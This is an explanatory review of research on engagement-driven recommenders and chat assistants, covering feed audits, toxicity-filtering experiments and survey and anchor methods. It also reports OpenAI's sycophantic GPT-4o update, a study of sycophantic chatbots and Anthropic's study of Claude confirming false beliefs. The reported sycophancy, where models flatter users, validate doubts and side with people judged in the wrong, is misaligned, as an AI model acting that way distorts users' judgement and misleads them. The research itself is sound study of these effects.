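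Videos that make people want to keep watching can also be better videos. Suppose that on feed A, v rises by 0.08 for every increase of 0.1 in p. As p increases, the viewer's utility first rises from +10 to a peak of +11, when she watches six videos, then falls to zero when she watches about 19. A team that compared session length with user surveys early on would see both rising and might conclude that it was safe to continue.

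The effect of a design feature depends on the feed too. Kleinberg and colleagues show that mixing kinds of item averages their values of p, q and v, and they suggest treating a break reminder as one kind of item. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder that has no value in itself, triggers no impulse and doesn't change the viewer's interest in the videos. On the version of feed A where p is 0.8, reminders shorten the session from 9 items to about 8.1 and raise her utility from +6 to +6.9. On the original feed A, where impulse wasn't a problem, reminders lower her utility from +10 to +9.4.

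The model treats the deliberate decision-maker's utility as the person's own, so a clip she enjoys after she meant to stop adds nothing to her utility. It also assumes that past use doesn't change how much she wants or likes the next item, which rules out habit and sensitisation. The model can show how longer sessions might be worse for people, but finding out how often they are requires evidence from real services.

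### Teaching a recommender what you want

A user could try to change what a feed shows her by ignoring the items she would rather not see. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort.

One of his examples is a person who plays music while working. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. The service maximises listening time, so it plays the singer. She can refuse, but if she accepts, how long she listens depends on impulse.

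Suppose a calm track is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. If she refuses a song, she gives up 8 now but gets 10 instead of 8 at each later step. If she values each step at a fraction g of the one before, accepting the singer every time is worth 8 ÷ (1 − g), while refusing once and getting calm music from then on is worth 10g ÷ (1 − g). Refusing is worth more only if she cares enough about later steps that g is above 0.8.

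Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1 ÷ (1 − g), roughly the number of steps she takes into account. Here it has to be longer than 5. In general, it has to exceed:

value of the preferred item ÷ (value of the preferred item − value of the tempting item)

If the singer's songs were worth 9 to the user, she would need a horizon of more than 10 steps for steering to be worthwhile. Steering is therefore hardest to justify when the tempting item is nearly as good as the preferred one. She loses only 1 unit per track in that case, but the loss adds up over a year of working days. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead does best, by her own short-sighted standard, to accept whatever the service plays.

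This threshold applies when too few people share her tastes to change what the service plays by default. The service has to infer what kind of user she is, and if most users are happy with the singer, it will start by assuming that she is too.

A button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance. If the singer's songs hold the listener's attention twice as long as calm tracks, and pressing the button counts as a loss of 1 unit for her, the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5. She gives up less because she can tell the service what she prefers while still listening to some of the songs.

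Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the service correctly works out their strategies. Real users may send the wrong signal without realising it, as people on X may have done when they replied to posts that conflicted with their stated values.

A service can also mistake the effects of its own ranking for people's preferences. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* describes MusicLab, an experiment in which participants saw songs by unknown artists ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Songs that got ahead early were easier to find, so they gained more downloads. A song's popularity varied widely between otherwise identical settings, and quality, as measured in a control condition, predicted popularity poorly. A recommender trained on those downloads would have learned partly from chance differences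 in the first few rankings.

### What Twitter's algorithm added

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a real recommender showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for them. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting engagement, such as whether the user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

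Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a newest-first feed. But participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the newest-first feed, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

The algorithm's selection also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side (0.24). After reading it, readers felt worse about their opponents (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

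The overall rating was positive, so the audit doesn't show that ranking by engagement is worse than not ranking at all. But a newest-first feed is easy to beat, because it takes into account only a tweet's author and age. One might have expected an algorithm trained on so much behaviour to do better than 0.06.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, keeping the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of roughly 20. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. However, this was almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Asking people what they want might therefore produce a calmer but more one-sided feed.

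This side effect may be avoidable. The researchers had chosen at random among tweets with the same rating. Choosing the less hostile ones instead greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. The pool of tweets was also very small, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it. People might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

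The result may also be specific to politics. Agan and colleagues, whose work the audit discusses, found the reverse on Facebook for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may favour their own group on impulse in some areas of life and deliberately in others.

### Hiding toxic posts

An audit compares feeds at one moment, so it can't show how people would behave if their feed changed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues changed people's feeds without the platforms' help in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). In July 2022, they recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of 391. Text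 counted as toxic if a language classifier predicted that more than three in ten people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

The extension hid about 7% of what these people would have seen. Compared with the control group, they spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a drop of 9%) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (7%), with no detectable change in time on Twitter. Facebook served them 27% fewer advertisements. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, such as Reddit, so competitors gained much of the lost time. Their own posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

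These changes in time are small, but a recommender trained on minutes or advertising views would learn from them to keep showing toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants to test whether people wanted such posts. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, although they earned nothing for it. The researchers then asked participants how much they would have to be paid to read similar posts in a future task.

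The answers depended on the kind of toxicity. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Swearing made no detectable difference to the price, and people found a post with swearing more entertaining than a milder version. A click on the comments could therefore come from amusement or from something closer to morbid curiosity, and a recommender that counted clicks would treat both the same.

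A later experiment suggests that people aren't necessarily better off without toxic posts. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit in a six-week study of 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among those whose feeds were filtered this way, and anxiety alone rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect, so the cause wasn't simply that people had less to read.

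The people with filtered feeds also became lonelier, and their symptoms worsened more if much of their feed came from peers rather than from large accounts. The researchers think that someone can learn even from a hostile post what the people around her are arguing about. If they are right, the time people spent on toxic posts was partly a sign of something they valued, and it would have been a mistake to treat the drop in Facebook minutes as pure gain. But the two experiments used different people and partly different platforms, and neither asked participants whether, on reflection, they approved of how they had used their feeds.

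### Three feeds on Bluesky

William Brady and his colleagues built whole feeds of their own, rather than hiding posts from a feed that someone else had ranked. They did this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes their eight-week experiment, run around the 2024 American election.

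The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to people who post extremely often and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive conversations more likely. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

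Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

This is better evidence about satisfaction than the browser experiments provide, because people judged the platform after using a feed for weeks. But it comes from one network with mostly left-leaning users, and Northwestern University doesn't say how much more they enjoyed it. The engagement feed changed what participants saw but had no significant effect on how often they posted, liked or shared, which is the activity such feeds are meant to encourage. They may still have read more without reacting.

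Experiments on other platforms have produced mixed results on whether a calmer feed reduces engagement. The Decoder reports that when researchers filtered hostile posts on X, people spent slightly less time there and gave fewer likes. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes algorithms that reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations with no such loss. The trade-off probably depends on what replaces the hostile posts, since a good replacement can also hold people's attention.

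### When engagement is a good target

Services have good reasons to train on engagement. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, about 42 million daily users of Twitter created roughly 400 million posts a day, while each user read only a few hundred. A general aim such as keeping people entertained is too vague for an engineer to use in choosing which posts to show each person. Engineers can use clicks and viewing times instead, because the service has them for almost every item that anyone sees. Survey answers are much rarer, which makes them harder to predict.

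Behaviour is also a check on good intentions. An editor may believe that his documentaries enrich people's lives, but the log will record whether viewers leave after two minutes. Economists have often trusted people's choices over their answers to questions, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, partly because the answers may not predict what people do. A service that ignored behaviour would have to rely on what people say about themselves or on its own opinion of what is good for them, and either could be badly wrong.

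Engagement is often correlated with value. Participants in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, and people tend to return to a search engine more often when it satisfies them. A recommender that learned nothing from behaviour would show people things they dislike, such as cricket scores to people who hate cricket.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximising session length is nearly the best a service can do for its users if no item is very likely to trigger the impulse to continue and all items are worth about the same. Suppose no item has more than a 5% chance of triggering that impulse, and every item is worth within 0.1 of 3 units. A user whose best possible feed would show her five items and leave her 10 units better off could then lose at most about 1.2 units if the service chose the feed with the longest sessions instead.

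Large video services rarely meet these conditions. Their videos vary enormously in value, and autoplay removes the moment when the deliberate decision-maker could step in. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* adds that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones, so training tends to favour whatever provokes them. A service can still use engagement more safely by comparing similar videos. Watch time may help it choose between two ten-minute tutorials on the same subject, but it can't show that a two-hour film is twelve times as valuable as either.

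The effect also depends on how strongly the service optimizes for engagement. In the example where moreish videos were also better ones, lengthening the session from five videos to six helped the viewer, but lengthening it to 19 erased everything she had gained. Engagement might therefore be a sensible way to filter out items that nobody wants, but a poor way to choose among the most compelling ones.

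How much a mistake harms the user depends on what else they could do with the time. In the model, the user loses W, the value of the alternative, with every item watched on impulse. For the viewer with the dripping tap, the alternative at midnight was sleep. Someone listening to music while cooking loses very little when the playlist runs on for another half hour, because she can keep cooking.

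## Does the same problem arise when chat assistants learn from their users' reactions?

Training a recommender on users' reactions changes which existing posts, songs or videos it shows. A chat assistant writes a new reply to every message, so training it on users' reactions changes what it writes. If people reward flattery, the assistant can learn to flatter each of them about whatever they have just mentioned.

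Chat assistants usually learn from users' reactions indirectly. Developers first train a *reward model* (also called a *preference model*) to predict how well people would receive a reply. They then use its predictions either to adjust the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely, or to pick the highest-scoring of several drafts. The reward model can learn from several kinds of reaction.

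| Signal | Construct it could reflect | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Satisfaction, or usefulness if the person already knows whether the reply worked | The reply agreed with her |
| Choice between two replies | Satisfaction with one compared with the other | One was longer or friendlier |
| Request for a new version of a reply | Dissatisfaction | She was curious what else she might get |
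| Conversation length | Attention, or satisfaction if she is chatting for fun | The assistant keeps misunderstanding her |
| Return visits | Satisfaction or usefulness | Habit, loneliness or a requirement at work |

Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a choice between two replies doesn't depend on how generously or harshly a person rates. But she may be choosing the better of two wrong answers. None of the signals is a good guide to considered approval, since people give most of them before they have time to reflect.

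### A companion trained for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argue that such a chatbot is meant to entertain, and that people who find it captivating will talk longer and return more often. They took GPT-J, a language model that is small by today's standards, and trained it further on novels. It drafted four versions of each reply, and a reward model chose which one to send.

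The researchers trained reward models on different reactions in the app's logs, then tested them on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
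| The user won't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The second model barely lengthened conversations but improved retention about twice as much as the first. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the second model probably did beat the first, but the third may be no better than the second. One explanation is that asking for a new version is a complaint about one particular reply, whereas the end of a conversation is weak evidence that the last reply was bad, because people stop chatting for many reasons, such as bedtime.

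Conversation length also depended on more than the quality of the replies. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%.

Star ratings were even less helpful. In the app, 84.3% of ratings were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model that predicted whether a user would give four stars had no detectable effect on conversation length. Models that predicted whether a user would give at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9–10%. Low ratings were apparently more informative than high ones, perhaps because people give four stars out of politeness but rarely give one star without a reason.

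### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such excessive agreement or flattery is usually called *sycophancy*.

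OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and the thumbs signal 30%, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.69. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The replies tie when the primary signal has 60%, so a modest change in the weights can change which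 reply training favours, even if the scores stay the same.

OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. That fits Chai's experience with low star ratings.

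Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' response. That response was weak confirmation by Campbell and Fiske's standard, because the test relied partly on the same kind of data as the training, so a bias towards flattery could easily affect both.

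Return visits apparently didn't reveal the problem either. The Decoder, summarising New York Times reporting, says daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's key measures of success. A candidate for the April update, called HH internally, did best in tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic.

OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery, as participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial seemed to tire slightly of warm chatbots. It would help less if OpenAI inferred long-term satisfaction from return visits, because people may return for the flattery.

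### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, which is almost exactly what usefulness means. OpenAI added that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

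The statement says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It doesn't explain how the company finds out whether people have done what they came for. Returning is reasonable evidence of usefulness when someone brings a new spreadsheet problem every week, but much weaker evidence when someone comes back every night to hear that her colleagues are all against her.

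OpenAI repeated part of this commitment when it announced plans to test advertising. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that advertisements do not influence its answers. But a company can pursue frequent use without optimising for time spent. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that OpenAI aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

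In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its advertising pilot had not affected measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed the advertisements. This is some evidence that the advertisements hadn't put people off. But measuring trust is a poor way to detect flattery, because flattery can increase trust.

### Higher ratings, fewer apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects people's ratings and judgement. In one experiment, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict, such as one over excluding someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to their 2025 preprint, the researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified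 and morally unacceptable.

People rated the agreeing version's replies 0.46 points higher for quality on a 7-point scale, and rated their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They also trusted it more. But they felt more in the right about the conflict (by 1.03 points) and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (by 0.49).

The experiment had no neutral version, so it's unclear how much of this came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The researchers had also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have behaved well, in which case the disapproving chatbot was the one that misled them.

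Their other two experiments are better evidence that flattery distorts judgement. In these, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Those who read an agreeing reply again felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

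One of these experiments also varied whether people thought a reply came from an AI system or a human. They trusted the supposed AI replies less and rated them lower, but those replies influenced their judgement just as much. A reply can therefore influence people even when they give it a low rating.

People didn't strongly dislike criticism. In the live experiment, the agreeing version scored 0.46 points, or about 9%, higher than the disapproving version, which implies that the disapproving version averaged about 5 out of 7. But even a small preference matters in training if it consistently favours the same kind of reply. Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made assistants more sycophantic. They didn't train any models to test this, but when they tested 11 models in 2025, the models sided, on average, 51% of the time with writers whom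 Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong.

### Ratings and regret in real conversations

Participants in these experiments gave their ratings before they learned that the researchers had chosen the chatbot's opinion in advance, and the researchers did not ask them again a month later. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of later regret in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

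In an Anthropic study, an AI model searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be weakening a user's own judgement. Claude could do this by confirming a false belief, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that depend on their values. The last two can lead people to do things they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for decisions.

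The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held across topics, so more generous ratings for conversations about relationships can't fully explain it. But people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the data can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

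Ratings were below average in conversations with signs that the user had already acted on Claude's moral judgements or used its words as their own. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". The ratings were low partly because the signs the researchers used to identify these cases often included regret.

People who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings. Most expressed no regret, presumably because they still thought the belief was true. As with wrong answers in AI search, users can't lower their ratings for mistakes they haven't noticed.

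Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would reward replies that take over a person's judgement. They created 360 prompts that invited such replies, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. This selection didn't substantially raise or lower the share of such replies. The model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why its scores didn't favour these replies as users' thumbs ratings did.

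### A clear goal but an early rating

People usually tell an assistant what they want, so its usefulness is easier to check than a feed's. If the viewer with the dripping tap asks which washer she needs, there is a right answer, and a developer can test an assistant on thousands of similar questions without waiting for anyone's reaction. If her next message is "It still leaks", that is much better evidence about usefulness than the number of minutes she spent watching a video.

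Her thumbs up is less reliable because, as with a web search, she may give it before she finds out that the washer doesn't fit. Training on it would then reward the wrong answer. Immediate ratings should be a better guide to usefulness in programming than in financial advice, because a programmer can run code and know within seconds whether it works, while someone who asks for advice about a pension may not find out for twenty years.

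Users with a clear goal may also still not approve of the result on reflection. The people who regretted sending messages Claude wrote had often asked for exact wording and received it. OpenAI's August statement says that if a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think it through instead of giving an answer. She may give that reply a thumbs down at first and be grateful for it a year later. But if she has already thought about it for months and wants a second opinion, the thumbs down may be fair.

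## Can attention, satisfaction, usefulness and approval be measured apart?

A thumbs down on a chatbot's advice can mean that the advice was useless, or only that it was unwelcome at the time. To find out which, a company can ask the user a more precise question, ask again later, or look for other behaviour that distinguishes the two.

### Better questions, better timing

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop of 18 people from industry and research. Five of the seven large platforms that took part were already using surveys about single items, such as "Is this post worth your time?" The paper's public examples run to 2023, so practice may have changed since. Platforms typically put such questions to a random sample of users, which removes one source of bias, because clicks and likes come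 disproportionately from a small number of very active people.

A survey's wording affects which of these it measures. "Do you like this post?" measures satisfaction. A person might find a post tedious and still answer yes to "Is this post good for the world?" Several people at the workshop had often found significant differences between the answers to questions like these, and even between the answers to whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry.

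"Worth your time" seems to fall between satisfaction and approval, but it is a low standard. People rarely choose anything except 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so the answers don't distinguish a post that was somewhat worthwhile from one that was very worthwhile. YouTube has dealt with this by using a scale that starts at "not good" and then has four grades of praise, ending in "absolutely outstanding".

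When a platform asks also affects what it measures. Some platforms ask about a person's last session when she starts the next one. By then the viewer with the dripping tap knows how tired she was in the morning, so her answer should be closer to considered approval than an answer at 11:50 would have been. But people who don't come back are never asked, and they may have the most regrets.

The main practical problem is that a platform has answers for only a tiny fraction of what it shows, so it trains a model to predict the rest from the content and people's behaviour. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variance. Weak predictions can still improve a feed when they influence millions of choices. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking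 of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But a model that relies on behaviour will tend to fail when people's answers don't match their behaviour. If most people who linger on a post call it worthwhile, the model may predict the same answer for someone who lingered and regretted it.

Surveys about a whole platform avoid the need to predict answers for each post, but most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little for an experiment to detect. An internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

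A company can also choose its survey question to suit its purpose. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the correlation isn't independent evidence for either measure, because Facebook would not have kept a question whose answers didn't correlate.

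### One signal to interpret the others

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) define the value of an item as P(V = 1 | behaviours) and propose a way to estimate it. The designer picks one signal whose meaning she is confident about, called the *anchor*, and uses it to work out what the other signals mean. Milli and colleagues tried this on Twitter's notifications, such as those telling users that people they followed had liked a tweet. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, which they assumed users never press on a notification they value.

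Some invented numbers show how the method works with two signals, the button and a reply. Suppose Twitter sends 100,000 notifications, and people press the button on 1,000 of them, or 1%. They reply to 1,000, and press the button on four of those, or 0.4%. Milli and colleagues start by assuming that people value half of all notifications. If replying makes no difference to whether someone presses the button on a notification she doesn't value, then:

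P(not valued | reply) = P(not valued) × P(press | reply) ÷ P(press) = 0.5 × 0.004 ÷ 0.01 = 0.2

A reply therefore means an 80% chance that the person valued the notification. All 1,000 presses fall on the 50,000 notifications that people didn't value, a rate of 2%. Four presses on notifications that got replies then imply that people didn't value about 200 of those notifications, because 2% of 200 is four.

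The same calculation gives an odd result for clicks. Suppose people click on 10,000 notifications and press the button on 150 of them. If they press it on 2% of the notifications they don't value, they didn't value 7,500 of those they clicked, so a click would lower the estimated chance that they valued a notification from 50% to 25%. With 250 presses, the estimate would be an impossible 12,500 unvalued clicks out of 10,000. Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with their simplest model, where most of the probabilities came out negative because people often clicked to see what a notification was about before deciding that they wanted fewer like it.

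They fixed this by letting the chance of a press depend on whether the person clicked, which requires an estimate of how often people click on notifications they don't value. They got that estimate from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, assuming that people valued none of them. Suppose people click on 6% of these random notifications. Then 3,000 of the 50,000 unvalued notifications got a click and the other 7,000 clicks were on valued ones, so a clicked notification now has a 70% chance of being valued. The press rate after an unvalued click is 150 out of 3,000, or 5%. If everyone who replies has clicked first, the four presses among the replies imply that only 80 of the notifications people replied to were unvalued, and the probability that a notification with a reply was valued rises to 92%.

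The change had a similar effect on Twitter's real data. The estimate for a click rose from 32% to 65%, for watching a video from 25% to 77%, and for a reply from 57% to 93%. The order of these behaviors matters more than the exact percentages, which depend on the assumption that people value half of all notifications. The estimates also depended on combinations of behaviors that a designer might not have thought of. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the person had opened the app from the notification (91%), but not if they were already in it when they clicked (64%).

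The estimate for replies calls for caution because people also reply to argue. Someone who enjoys a fight, or wants to keep an eye on her opponents, has no reason to press "See less often", so the model would count her angry reply as a sign of value. In the invented example, the 70% for a click comes entirely from the comparison with random notifications, not from the anchor. Milli and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may raise the click rate without raising value, in which case this comparison would overstate how well clicks indicate value.

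They tested the model by checking whether the order of the behaviours made sense, and suggested also comparing its estimates with survey answers. They rejected the "favourite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark tweets or end conversations. "See less often" is clearer, but a person presses it while looking at the notification, so it probably reflects dissatisfaction at that moment. A designer who wanted to measure considered approval could in principle use an answer given the next day as the anchor instead.

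### Visits that come later

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) look at when people return and ignore what they do during a session. They borrow Kleinberg and colleagues' idea that a person has an impulsive and a deliberate decision-maker, and assume that both can bring the person back. In their model, a session that appealed only to impulse creates a strong urge to return that soon fades. A valuable session has a weaker effect at first, but it lasts longer.

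In their model, the rate at which someone visits is a constant plus a contribution from every past session:

Contribution = a₁ × b₁ × e^(−b₁s) + a₂ × b₂ × e^(−b₂s)

Here *s* is the time since that session, a₁ is the expected number of further visits the session prompts through impulse, and a₂ is the expected number it prompts through value. b₁ and b₂ are the rates at which the impulse and value effects fade. Agarwal and colleagues set b₁ to 4 and b₂ to 1 in most of their simulations.

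Suppose that, with time measured in days, a moreish session has an a₁ of 0.4 and an a₂ of 0.1, while a valuable session has an a₁ of 0.1 and an a₂ of 0.4. A hundred sessions of either kind directly prompt 50 more visits, so counting return visits would not distinguish them. But the moreish sessions prompt 46 visits within a day and 4 later, while the valuable ones prompt 35 within a day and 15 later. The method estimates value from this difference in timing.

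Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if they fade at different speeds and what the service shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before. Many real recommenders probably break the second condition because they adapt to each user's history.

So far the evidence comes only from simulated users. Recommending items by their estimated value gave these users the most value possible, while recommending by value and impulse combined gave them little more than half as much once value and impulse conflicted even slightly. The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, however, so the results test the mathematics more than the psychology. The method also needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that much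 data. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the data of similar people.

Some results from real platforms fit the idea that measuring over a longer period helps distinguish value from impulse. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, mainly terms that demoted clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen further after three months.

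The method's weak point is its assumption that impulse fades faster than value. The mathematics only separates a fast effect from a slow one, and Agarwal and colleagues call the slow one "utility" (in the economists' sense). In incentive-sensitisation theory, an urge can last for months after the pleasure has gone. If an app caused such an urge, the method would count the user's craving as utility and recommend more of whatever caused it. The researchers acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction, and that people may keep returning to a service even when it doesn't help them meet their goals.

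### Putting a price on it

Economists often measure how much people value a free service by asking how much money they would accept to give it up. To encourage honest answers, the researcher later picks an offer at random and pays it only to people who asked for that amount or less. Suppose a student would give up TikTok for $40 but says $60. If the offer is $50, she misses a deal she would have liked, so she does best to tell the truth.

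The price a person puts on a service combines all her reasons for valuing it into one number. This is useful for comparing the service with other things she could have, but it can't separate pleasure from usefulness, or either from habit. The price is closest to what Kahneman calls decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices.

The price people put on a service can also change after they go without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a randomly chosen group deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These people knew less about the news but reported higher well-being, and they spent more time with family and friends and watching television alone. Afterwards they used Facebook less and put a lower value on it. Their first price may have been too high because they wrongly expected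 to miss Facebook. Or the month away may have changed what they wanted, in which case both prices were accurate when they gave them.

Another difficulty is that what people lose by leaving a platform depends on who else stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to value four weeks of TikTok or Instagram in three situations. In the last, every participating student at their university, including them, would deactivate their account.

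| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit while others stay | Would want $55 | Would want $47 |
| To quit when the researchers also ask other students to quit | Would want $39 | Would want $37 |
| For everyone taking part to quit | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The usual measure compares using TikTok with being left out while everyone else uses it, and by that measure the average user gains $55. Compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok, she loses $24. These figures imply that being left out is $79 worse for her than nobody using it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people use something they would prefer did not exist.

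*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that 83% of students who didn't use TikTok would also pay for everyone to quit. Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying. There was no such trap for map apps, so the result doesn't simply reflect a dislike of phones or technology companies.

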